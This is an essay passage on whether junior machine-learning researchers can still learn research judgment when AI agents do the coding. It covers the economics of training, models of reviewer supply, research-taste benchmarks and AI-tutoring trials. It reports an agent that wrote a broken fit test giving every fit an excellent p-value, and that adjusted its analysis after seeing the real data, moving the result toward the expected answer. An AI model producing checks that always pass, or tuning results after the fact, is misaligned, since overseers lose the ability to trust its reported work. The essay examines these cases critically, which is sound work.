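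Checking is also sometimes much easier than Feng and Liu suggest. The reviewer in the invented example can expose the fault by asking for ten new templates, without reading any code. Agents working with Zhu and colleagues studied how to simplify circuits by merging parts, and a four-part example was enough to show that a promising merge could make the result worse. Tests like these take little work, but it is hard to know which one to ask for. Hands-on work probably helps with that, but it isn't always enough. The experienced researchers who built the eight lie detectors had not found all the detectors' faults. One of the people who did find them, Lennart Bürger, had earlier helped develop one of the detectors.

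### Teaching judgment earlier

Others think students spend too long on implementation. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) say that a typical analysis of particle-collider data takes years, during which a student writes thousands of lines of code much like code that already exists. They argue that this teaches the student little after a short initial phase. Their agents carried out six analyses from short prompts in about ten hours each. If agents do the coding, students can practise asking good questions and deciding whether to trust a result, as senior physicists do.

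The best reason to believe this is that a student could see many more cases by examining an agent's analyses. A student who examined one every two weeks would see about a hundred in four years, while a student who completes a single analysis in that time learns from only one set of mistakes.

Agents also make instructive mistakes. In the analysis of a Higgs boson decay, an agent wrote a faulty test of how well its model fitted the data. The test gave every fit a seemingly excellent p-value of about 0.99. When a model is correct, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that five independent fits would all exceed 0.98 is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. A student who knows this can tell from the p-values alone that the test is broken. The agent eventually replaced it with a standard test, and the main fit only just passed, with a p-value of 0.065.

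In the same analysis, the agent first measured a signal strength of 0.34, where the accepted theory predicts 1. It then improved its treatment of a background process and got 1.20. Moreno and colleagues consider the change justified, and both results have an uncertainty of more than 1. But the agent made the change after seeing the real data, and the change moved the result closer to the expected answer. A reviewer should ask whether the agent would have looked for the problem if the first result had been 1.20.

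In similar work by Zhu and colleagues, one faculty member and seven students ran eight research projects with AI agents, mostly letting the agents choose the algorithms. Some of the students had never published a paper, but they worked with real proofs and programs and saw ideas fail. In one project, the agents took 4.8 hours to find a new way to connect points on a chip, and the team then worked through the proof.

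Neither paper shows that students learn judgment this way. Moreno and colleagues did not study students. Zhu and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure learning, and they note that a supervisor can now learn less from a finished manuscript about what a student understands. They also don't report whether a student or the faculty member noticed the silent faults. Senior physicists are a poor precedent because most of them wrote code for years before they started judging other people's.

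Moreno and colleagues want every physicist to be able to read an agent's code and check it. They do not explain how students would learn to read code well without writing much of it. In the web-game experiment, even students who reviewed an agent's edits file by file understood their code less well on average than those who wrote their own. That gap may be acceptable if students use the time they save to examine many more experiments, but nobody has tested this.

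### Expertise and success in 400,000 coding sessions

Records of coding-agent use may appear to support less emphasis on coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified" success required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation.

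| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

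So knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a programmer, but that knowledge may itself come from hands-on work. Anthropic gives the example of an expert accountant who has never used Python, but who specifies exactly which rules a script must follow and notices the month-end case it gets wrong. The accountant presumably learned this by doing accounts. For a machine-learning researcher, the equivalent is running experiments, which has so far meant writing code.

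The data also can't show who notices silent faults. In the invented example, the code would run, the tests would pass and the researcher would thank the agent for the 98% result, so the session would probably count as a verified success. "Trouble" in this data means visible trouble, such as an error or a complaint.

Another weakness is that the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts as the outcome, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went well. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. The gap between novices and others is too consistent to ignore, but part of it may come from the rating method.

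### Skills that may go the way of hand arithmetic

The third view is that some research skills will stop mattering. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) compare these skills to arithmetic after the calculator. People still need to understand multiplication, but nobody needs to do it quickly by hand. They argue that each field should identify which skills are already like this and stop spending years on them. Students who start training now will work for decades, so fields should base this choice on the models those students will use later in their careers.

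They also think that agents far ahead of people could be the best teachers a field has had. Their precedent is Go, where people's moves became better and more original after programs overtook the best human players. A research agent could in principle do the same for a student by criticising every experiment the student designs, at any hour, which no supervisor has time to do.

Comparing agents to calculators works well for syntax and plotting, where mistakes are usually visible. It works less well for faults that raise no error, because agents are less reliable than calculators and still split datasets badly. Even calculator users need enough number sense to notice that they mistyped 49 × 21 when the answer isn't close to 1,000. A reviewer likewise needs a sense of which scores are plausible. People will need this less if agents become reliable at finding each other's faults, but they will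 still need a way to judge that reliability.

Go is also easier to teach, because a program can score each move and the game soon has a winner. A research agent can be wrong about an experiment, and a beginner may not notice. The students Bo and colleagues studied all thought they had learned something from ChatGPT, mostly syntax and the names of settings. They gained no confidence in their ability to debug, and ChatGPT did little to correct their misconceptions. They used a small 2024 model that was not set up as a tutor, so a modern agent might teach far better.

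Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves raise the most serious doubt, which is that practising a skill may be how people come to understand it. This is why children still learn arithmetic by hand. They cite an experiment in which an AI tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by unrestricted AI, but left students no better than those without AI. They know of no tested way to reach an experienced researcher's level of understanding without years of producing research.

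### The study that would settle the matter

All three positions imply predictions about the same skill, but no published experiment appears to have trained machine-learning beginners with and without AI and then tested how well they find errors in research. The closest is probably Wiles and colleagues' experiment with management consultants. One task was to find errors in an AI's plan for predicting who would take out a mortgage, and to explain why a model performed poorly. But the later test, taken without AI, had only five short questions, such as the chance of getting three heads in a row, and none required finding an error.

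*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of lung-cancer diagnosis, has a more useful design. It randomly assigned 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital, all new to reading scans, to a 25-minute workshop with or without AI, and separately to diagnosing patients afterwards with or without it. We can therefore distinguish between what people learn from AI and what they can do while they have it.

A study of future reviewers could assign new doctoral students at random to one of four groups for a term:

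- The first group would write and debug its own experiments.
- The second would delegate them to agents.
- The third would also delegate, and spend the time saved looking for faults in finished studies, with feedback from an experienced researcher.
- The fourth would do the same as the third with feedback from an AI.

At the end of the term, and again six months later, everyone would review twenty studies without AI, each with its paper, data, code and logs. Ten would contain a silent fault that the researchers had planted, and ten would be sound. Everyone would then review another set with AI, because most of them will work that way.

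The sound studies are essential, because a student who distrusts everything would find every fault. A standard measure that allows for this is

d′ = z(share of faulty studies flagged) − z(share of sound studies flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A student who flags 80% of the faulty studies and 60% of the sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. One who flags 70% and 20% has a d′ of 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36, and is the better reviewer despite finding fewer faults.

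A study needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups. For a medium effect of 0.5, that is 64 per group, or 256 across four groups, so several universities would have to take part. They would also need to record the first group's screens, because many people in the Trio pilots used AI when told not to.

Some of the planted faults should be of kinds no group had practised on. If the third group matched the first on familiar faults but missed more unfamiliar ones, practice in reviewing would have taught students only a checklist of known faults, and they would still need to run experiments themselves. If the third group did as well as the first on both, doctoral programmes could safely cut much of the coding.

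## Who will train the next reviewers, and how many will be needed

Researchers still dispute whether future reviewers have to learn by running experiments. If they do, somebody has to pay for the years when they run them slowly and badly. Juniors have mostly funded this themselves by accepting less pay than their routine work was worth. AI now does much of that work, so laboratories and supervisors have less reason to take juniors on. Whether this leads to a shortage of reviewers also depends on how much of the reviewing AI takes over.

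### How juniors pay for their training

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts a lower wage than that in return for learning the trade. Similarly, a doctoral student in a machine-learning group tunes baselines and keeps training runs going, and the supervisor gets papers that would otherwise not exist.

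Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". This seems well under way in AI research. OpenAI says that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same impact as giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer, compared with 2024 (quoted in ptd, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, 2026). A new hire who would have spent their first year on research engineering has less to offer a team that already has such help.

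But AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which raises the value of training someone. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the race between these two effects. Everything turns on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

R = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

An earlier version of Garicano and Rayo's paper divided by AI's output on its own, which is nearly the same. Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever R is above e (about 2.72).

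A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. The junior has no savings and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the firm keeps everything the junior produces and teaches gradually. Let y(t) be the junior's yearly output after t years, Y the yearly output of a fully trained person, and r the rate at which both sides discount the future. A junior who leaves after t years earns y(t) a year from then on, which is worth y(t)/r. A junior who stays unpaid until training ends in year T then earns Y a year, which at time t is worth e^(−r(T−t)) × Y/r. If the firm teaches too fast, the junior leaves. The most it can have taught by year t is therefore

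y(t) = Y × e^(−r(T−t))

Adding up the junior's discounted output over the whole training period gives the firm a gain of

T × Y × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r, and the junior's output at the start is then Y/e. The firm does best by quickly teaching the junior enough to produce 37% of what an expert does, then spreading the rest of the teaching over 1/r years. With r = 20%, that is five years, about as long as a doctorate.

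AI changes nothing here until it can produce more than 37% of an expert's output, at which point R falls below e. The firm then has to teach the junior more before getting any useful work, which leaves it less knowledge to trade for that work. Training shrinks to ln(R)/r years.

| Ratio R | Length of training | Firm's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5.0 years | 1.8 |
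| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 0.8 |

The gain falls slowly at first and then quickly. If recruiting and teaching a junior costs the firm a year of an expert's output, training is still worthwhile at R = 1.5 but stops being worthwhile at about R = 1.3. This is why Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, warns of collapse below the threshold, especially where hiring costs are high. A rise in Y would increase the gain, but it would also increase the cost of training if that cost is mainly an expert's time.

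Nobody seems to have measured R for machine-learning research. The model also fits companies better than universities, because grants pay many doctoral students and funders usually want to train people. But supervisors still choose between a student and an agent. In Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), scientists compare AI to a very good graduate student who answers in minutes instead of a week. When they try out an idea with AI, a student loses a chance to learn how to turn a vague idea into a research problem. The essay predicts that involving students will become a form of mentorship that supervisors have to choose even though it slows the work down. This is plausible, although the essay is based on conversations rather than a count of supervisors.

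### Why laboratories may leave the training to others

A laboratory that trains people may also lose them to one that doesn't. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms have little reason to pay for skills that are just as useful to a competitor. Research judgment is one of those skills. Becker argued that workers would pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned. Silicon Continent explains that juniors' routine work let firms recover their costs before the juniors left. Without that work, a company can pay for five years of someone's training and lose them to a competitor before recovering the cost.

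An invented example shows how this can prevent training that would benefit everyone. Training a reviewer costs a laboratory 2 units, and the reviewer's work will later be worth 3 units to whichever laboratory employs them. Half of all trained reviewers leave for a competitor that has trained nobody. A laboratory expects to get back only 1.5 units for the 2 it spends, so it trains nobody, although the industry would gain 1 unit from each reviewer trained. Competition for senior AI researchers is fierce enough to make this realistic. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called packages of $100 million over four years "pretty cheap" for the value these people create.

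*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming poaching. In its model, novices pick up experts' skills by doing routine tasks beside them. An expert who automates those tasks gets the savings, while much of the loss falls on later generations, who have no say. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Ide estimates that automating 30% of such tasks could lower yearly growth in US output per person by 0.35 percentage points. The estimate leaves out anything AI might add to innovation, so it's a poor guide to AI research.

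Ide also finds that automating a task that teaches nothing does not harm skills, which supports letting agents fix mismatched software versions. Another of Ide's results is that if firms stopped using juniors for only twenty years and then created new jobs for them, growth would recover but the stock of tacit knowledge would be permanently smaller.

All the remedies Kellogg Insight lists move the cost to someone else. Firms could require people to work for reduced pay for some years after their training, which would stop competitors from hiring them but would leave juniors with less money and freedom. Governments could offer grants or loans. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wages during some certified training, according to Silicon Continent, and the United Kingdom charges large employers 0.5% of payroll to fund apprenticeships. Rayo would prefer universities to teach general principles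 well enough that graduates start above the level of AI. But that level keeps rising, and a degree takes years to redesign.

Laboratories could instead share the cost. They all hire from the same small pool, so a joint programme would lose less to poaching than a private one. The nearest thing in AI safety is probably MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It has no shortage of candidates. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 600 people reached the third stage of applications for its empirical projects in summer 2026. Of these, 394 took a test of research taste, whose possible results included "Cheated", meaning the applicant had misused AI.

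Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship. Both the Trio experiment and one of the main tests of AI's research judgment came out of it, so fellows evidently still produce work worth paying for. But laboratories seldom publish what they spend on fellowships and residencies, so it is hard to tell whether they are training more people as routine work loses its value. Four months is also a small part of the time it takes to become an expert reviewer.

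### How a shortage would develop

A simple model shows how slowly a fall in training would become visible:

next year's reviewers = (1 − q) × this year's reviewers + p × juniors who began L years ago

Let q be the share of reviewers who leave each year, p the share of juniors who become reviewers, and L the number of years it takes a junior to become one. Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 reviewers, of whom 8% leave each year, and takes on 200 juniors a year, of whom 40% become reviewers. It loses 80 reviewers a year and gains 80, so the total stays at 1,000.

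If the intake halves to 100, and p falls to 30% because juniors who delegate their work learn less from it, the field gains only 30 reviewers a year. The number of reviewers then falls toward 375, where the 8% lost each year equals the 30 gained. If L is five years, this decline takes a long time.

| Years after the intake fell | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 950 |
| 10 | 787 |
| 15 | 646 |
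| 25 | 493 |
| Eventually | 375 |

The number of reviewers does not fall for the first five years, because the people who become reviewers in that time started before the change. If the field notices the drop in year 6 and immediately restores both its intake and its training, the number still falls to about 754 in year 11, because six small cohorts have already started. Recovering half of the loss then takes about eight years.

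Halving the intake alone would eventually leave 500 reviewers, and the lower p alone would leave 750. In reality, a shortage would raise pay and attract physicists and statisticians, who might need less than five years. The model also treats all reviewers as equally good, but a field could keep its numbers up by lowering its standards.

Surgery offers a precedent for a fall in p. In a 2019 study, Matt Beane compared how trainees learned open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals over two years, and then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery the surgeon needs more than one pair of hands, so trainees help from the start and gradually do more. With a robot, a surgeon at a console can do nearly the whole operation alone, so trainees mostly watched, and only a minority became competent.

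Those who did often broke with the approved way of training. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators, studied recordings, and found chances to operate near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Beane found that the supply of experts was falling relative to demand, even though hospitals still had trainees in the operating room.

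Agents could put a junior researcher in much the same position. A senior researcher with several agents no longer needs a junior's help, and a junior who attends the meetings may learn as little as a trainee watching a robot. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane imagines an apprentice to a sculptor in ancient Athens who fetches wood and hauls marble, and watches the master all day because his errands keep him in the workshop. An article in TD Magazine blames the loss of such contact on "novice-optional" work. It argues that managers think of work as requiring skill and overlook that work also builds it.

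Juniors can practice more freely in machine learning than in surgery because ruining a small training run hurts no one, whereas hospitals have good reason to keep unskilled trainees away from patients.

### Whether entry-level hiring is falling

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the largest US payroll provider up to July 2025. According to Ide, they found that employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, fell by about 13% after generative AI arrived, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

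Other evidence is consistent with this but weaker. Silicon Continent cites an analysis of 650 million LinkedIn profiles by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that hiring of new graduates had fallen by 25%. Unemployment among new US graduates had risen 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers. One technology executive told the New York Times that his company had stopped hiring programmers below mid-level. Garicano stresses that the graduate figures are only correlations over time.

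The decline may have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired too many people in 2021, interest rates then rose, and remote work made juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accounted for these by comparing workers of different ages within the same firm, which rules out causes that affect everyone in a firm equally. But a firm that is short of money may cut its juniors first, with or without AI. AI is also unlikely to explain the first part of the decline, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and early versions could hardly replace a programmer. Garicano mentions a study from Brazil that found a different pattern.

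Garicano argues that the effect depends on whether AI works alone. Job losses are concentrated where it replaces tasks, while tools that advise a person, such as the one for call-centre staff, help novices most. If this is right, the move from chat assistants to coding agents should have made things worse for juniors since the payroll figures ended. Those figures can't confirm this, and a recovery in technology hiring could have offset any harm.

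There is much less evidence on machine-learning research. Job figures for software developers are a poor guide to doctoral places, which depend on grants. Data & Society reports that some disciplines have cut or paused doctoral admissions, but because of uncertain funding, not AI. So the halving of the intake remains hypothetical. A fall in p is easier to believe, since experiments have found that people can learn less when AI does the work. But nobody has followed junior researchers for long enough to measure such a fall.

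### Whether AI can do the judging

The number of reviewers a field needs depends on how much research it produces, how much of this people have to check and how long each check takes:

reviewers needed = studies per year × share that people check × hours per check / hours per reviewer

The number of reviewers the field needs depends on which judgments AI can make. Suppose 1,000 are enough today, when people check everything. If agents increase the number of studies fivefold and people check one in five, the field still needs 1,000. If AI can instead safely handle 95% of all checks, the field needs 250, and even the eventual 375 reviewers in the supply model would be more than enough.

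*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

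Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or about 5.2 percentage points. If all 19 models in the chart of results had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing.

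Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, with two scoring near chance and one below it. Part of the reason may be a bias that Baig and colleagues found in the earlier models. When two proposals answered the same question, models often preferred the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. The models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the proposals swapped places.

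The human score of 77% also needs careful interpretation, because it applies only to pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better to a confident researcher who had talked it over. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so some were still fairly junior. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

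If people can judge proposals reliably only after discussing them, reviewing takes more people than it seems to. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring proposals for five questions and another hour discussing them. With four researchers on each of the 45 questions, the work came to 90 hours and produced 92 usable comparisons.

Models look much stronger at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data. A fixed coding agent wrote and ran all the code, so the participants only had to design experiments and interpret the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI. The measure of taste was

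compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including salaries. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

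These results do not contradict TASTE, because the tasks in TasteVal came with a fast and accurate score. A model could try something, see whether the score went up and try again. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be chance, and the experts always had the scoring method, so they might also have done worse without it. But a reviewer normally has no such score and has to judge whether the result reported in the paper is meaningful.

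The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 otherwise rivaled the best experts, but it rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, a precaution that keeps lucky results from misleading reviewers.

Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component, but none of the experts' submissions had one either.

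Where success is easy to measure, people may already have little to add. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten faults, such as deception, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a test, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. They warn that on tasks that are hard to check, an agent's mistakes could get past the people supervising it.

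Other tests show a similar gap between carrying out research and choosing it:

- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose 415 small experiments and ran nearly all of them. AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. But there was no evidence that an agent's top choice was better than whichever experiment it had written down first.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human research communities, including one in machine-learning systems, and found that the models' taste fell well short. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success.
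- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The IdeaTaste result gives reason to doubt that reviewing will get easier, because a weak proposal that reads as well as a strong one takes more expertise to reject. Laboratories seem to agree that people should choose among proposals for now. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence of any of four leading laboratories relying on agents to set research agendas.

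AI will therefore probably first reduce the number of people needed to check measurable results. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that delegating such tasks would free researchers to decide which measures are worth improving and to interpret surprising results. That would help research, but it would leave juniors with fewer easy judgments to practise on before they face the hard ones.

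### A doctorate is longer than the forecasts

A US doctorate in computer science usually takes at least five years, so a student who started in autumn 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when that student will be about 18 months into the degree.

If OpenAI succeeds, the reviewer shortage may never matter. In the supply model, the number of reviewers does not fall until the sixth year, and by 2032 AI might review research better than people do. The TasteVal trend gives this view some support. If the compute multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would pass 100 by March 2028. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. On this view, a laboratory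 that trains reviewers today is using years of its experts' time to teach a skill that will be obsolete when the training ends.

However, this is a company's target rather than a forecast, and some current evidence is less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on a new benchmark that it cannot. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Models improve quickly, so neither result is strong evidence about 2031. But the scores on TASTE had not improved by November, and an extrapolation from tasks with clear scores may not hold for tasks without them.

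Even if AI can automate research, people will still have to judge how reliable AI reviewers are, and those without expertise of their own tend to follow the AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it could not solve. They did about 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI, because the model's answers sounded confident and they did not notice the errors.

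A field may need human reviewers most around 2028, if agents by then produce most of the research but nobody yet knows how far to trust them to check it. Taking on more juniors now would hardly help at that point, because nearly all the reviewers of 2028 have already started training. A laboratory worried about 2028 should instead try to keep its reviewers and teach its current juniors better. In the invented field of 1,000 reviewers, cutting the share who leave from 8% to 5% would add 30 people within a year, whereas doubling the intake would add no reviewers for five years.

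Laboratories have to choose how many reviewers to train for the 2030s without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. Training too few is the worse mistake, because a laboratory that lacks reviewers in 2032 can't train them in time. Training a reviewer who turns out not to be needed uses some money and supervision, but that person still knows a lot about machine learning. If lacking a reviewer is ten times as bad as training one who isn't needed, training is worthwhile unless the chance of needing them is below about 10%. Few people could honestly put it that low. But much of the harm from a shortage would fall on the field as a whole, while each laboratory pays for its own training, so laboratories may train too few people even if they accept this argument.

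## Training methods that keep the learner practising

A laboratory that takes on juniors still has to stop them from handing all their practice to an AI agent. The proposed methods differ mainly in how much they let the AI do for the learner. Researchers have tested some in large randomized trials, though mostly on school pupils and undergraduates, while others are only proposals.

### Hints instead of answers

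*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to ask for the pupil's own work first, give the smallest hint possible and never reveal the full solution.

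| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no clear difference) |

GPT Tutor avoided the loss but did not measurably raise exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about 9% lower to 7% higher. Pupils who used its hints more than doubled their practice scores, yet they learned about as much as pupils who practised with a textbook.

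Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that its faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. They conclude that pupils were copying answers without working through them. A model from 2026 would solve nearly all these problems, which would make copying more tempting.

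The hints may explain only part of the result. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, so it was more accurate than GPT Base as well as less likely to give away the answer. Teachers had to spend time preparing this material for each of 57 problems, and pupils spent 13% longer with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. A supervisor could prepare similar notes for a student who is reimplementing a well-known method, but not for one running a new experiment, because nobody knows the answer yet.

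### Two university trials with opposite results

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own classes. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes on applied subjects, including statistics, optimization and machine learning. Randomly chosen classes used their tools immediately, and the rest started a term later. Compared with earlier years, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools than in those still waiting for them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

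Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. They also built exam practice, simulations and role-play, and the average class used AI for three teaching purposes. The trial was too small to show which of these worked. Making the tool withhold answers was also hard. One instructor rewrote a prompt several times, and the tool still answered the discussion questions.

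Access to an AI tutor appeared to lower grades and online participation at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. A randomly chosen half of the instructors added an AI study assistant to their course websites. Among classes taking the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their students took part less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions. Across all courses, the estimated drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which chance could more easily explain.

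However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant tried it, and that 40% of these had a single session. If the whole drop had come from the users, their grades would have to have fallen by roughly 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, which is not credible. Access may have changed the courses in some other way, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, said in Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that it gave no clear findings.

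The Maryland trial is also a poor test of hints, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. According to Liu and colleagues, students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. The trial shows that students offered a tutor may not practise with it. The instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues could partly prevent this by building AI into their courses.

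Making learners work alone before they get help isn't always best. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 higher than those who had to read on their own first. This suggests that a new student who is stuck on an unfamiliar idea should be able to ask about it straight away. It doesn't contradict the rule that most of Li and colleagues' instructors adopted, because reading a textbook is different from attempting a problem.

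### Explanations instead of solutions

A learner can also use an ordinary chat assistant but ask it only for explanations. In the Trio experiment, people who chose to work this way did well on the quiz. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) studied the same choice among students at a German university, nearly all new to Python.

Lehmann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments, with 107 and 69 participants in the analysis. Participants took a test, spent 45 minutes on a course of 24 short lessons, each with a practice question, and then took a similar test. Half of them could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) during the lessons but not during the tests. In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the team had not intended. The team allowed both in the second experiment, three weeks later.

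| | Practice questions solved | Improvement between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copying blocked, no AI | 15.1 | 4.8 questions |
| Copying blocked, with AI | 16.3 | 5.4 questions |
| Copying allowed, no AI | 14.3 | 4.2 questions |
| Copying allowed, with AI | 18.0 | 5.0 questions |

AI made no clear difference to how much participants improved in either experiment. When copying was allowed, AI users sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, and the share of messages requesting solutions rose from 42% to 64%. The number of requests for explanations stayed about the same. In the second experiment, 42% of requests for solutions came from people who had not attempted the question.

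Lehmann and colleagues then compared the AI users in the two experiments, adjusting for their scores on the first test and other differences. Those who could copy solved 1.73 more practice questions. At any given number of practice questions solved, however, they got 1.41 fewer questions right on the final test. Each extra practice question was worth about 0.67 test questions, so the overall effect of copying was

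0.67 × 1.73 (more topics covered) − 1.41 (weaker understanding of each) ≈ −0.25

which is close to zero. A similar calculation suggests that each request for an explanation went with 0.25 more test questions right, and each request for a solution with 0.31 fewer.

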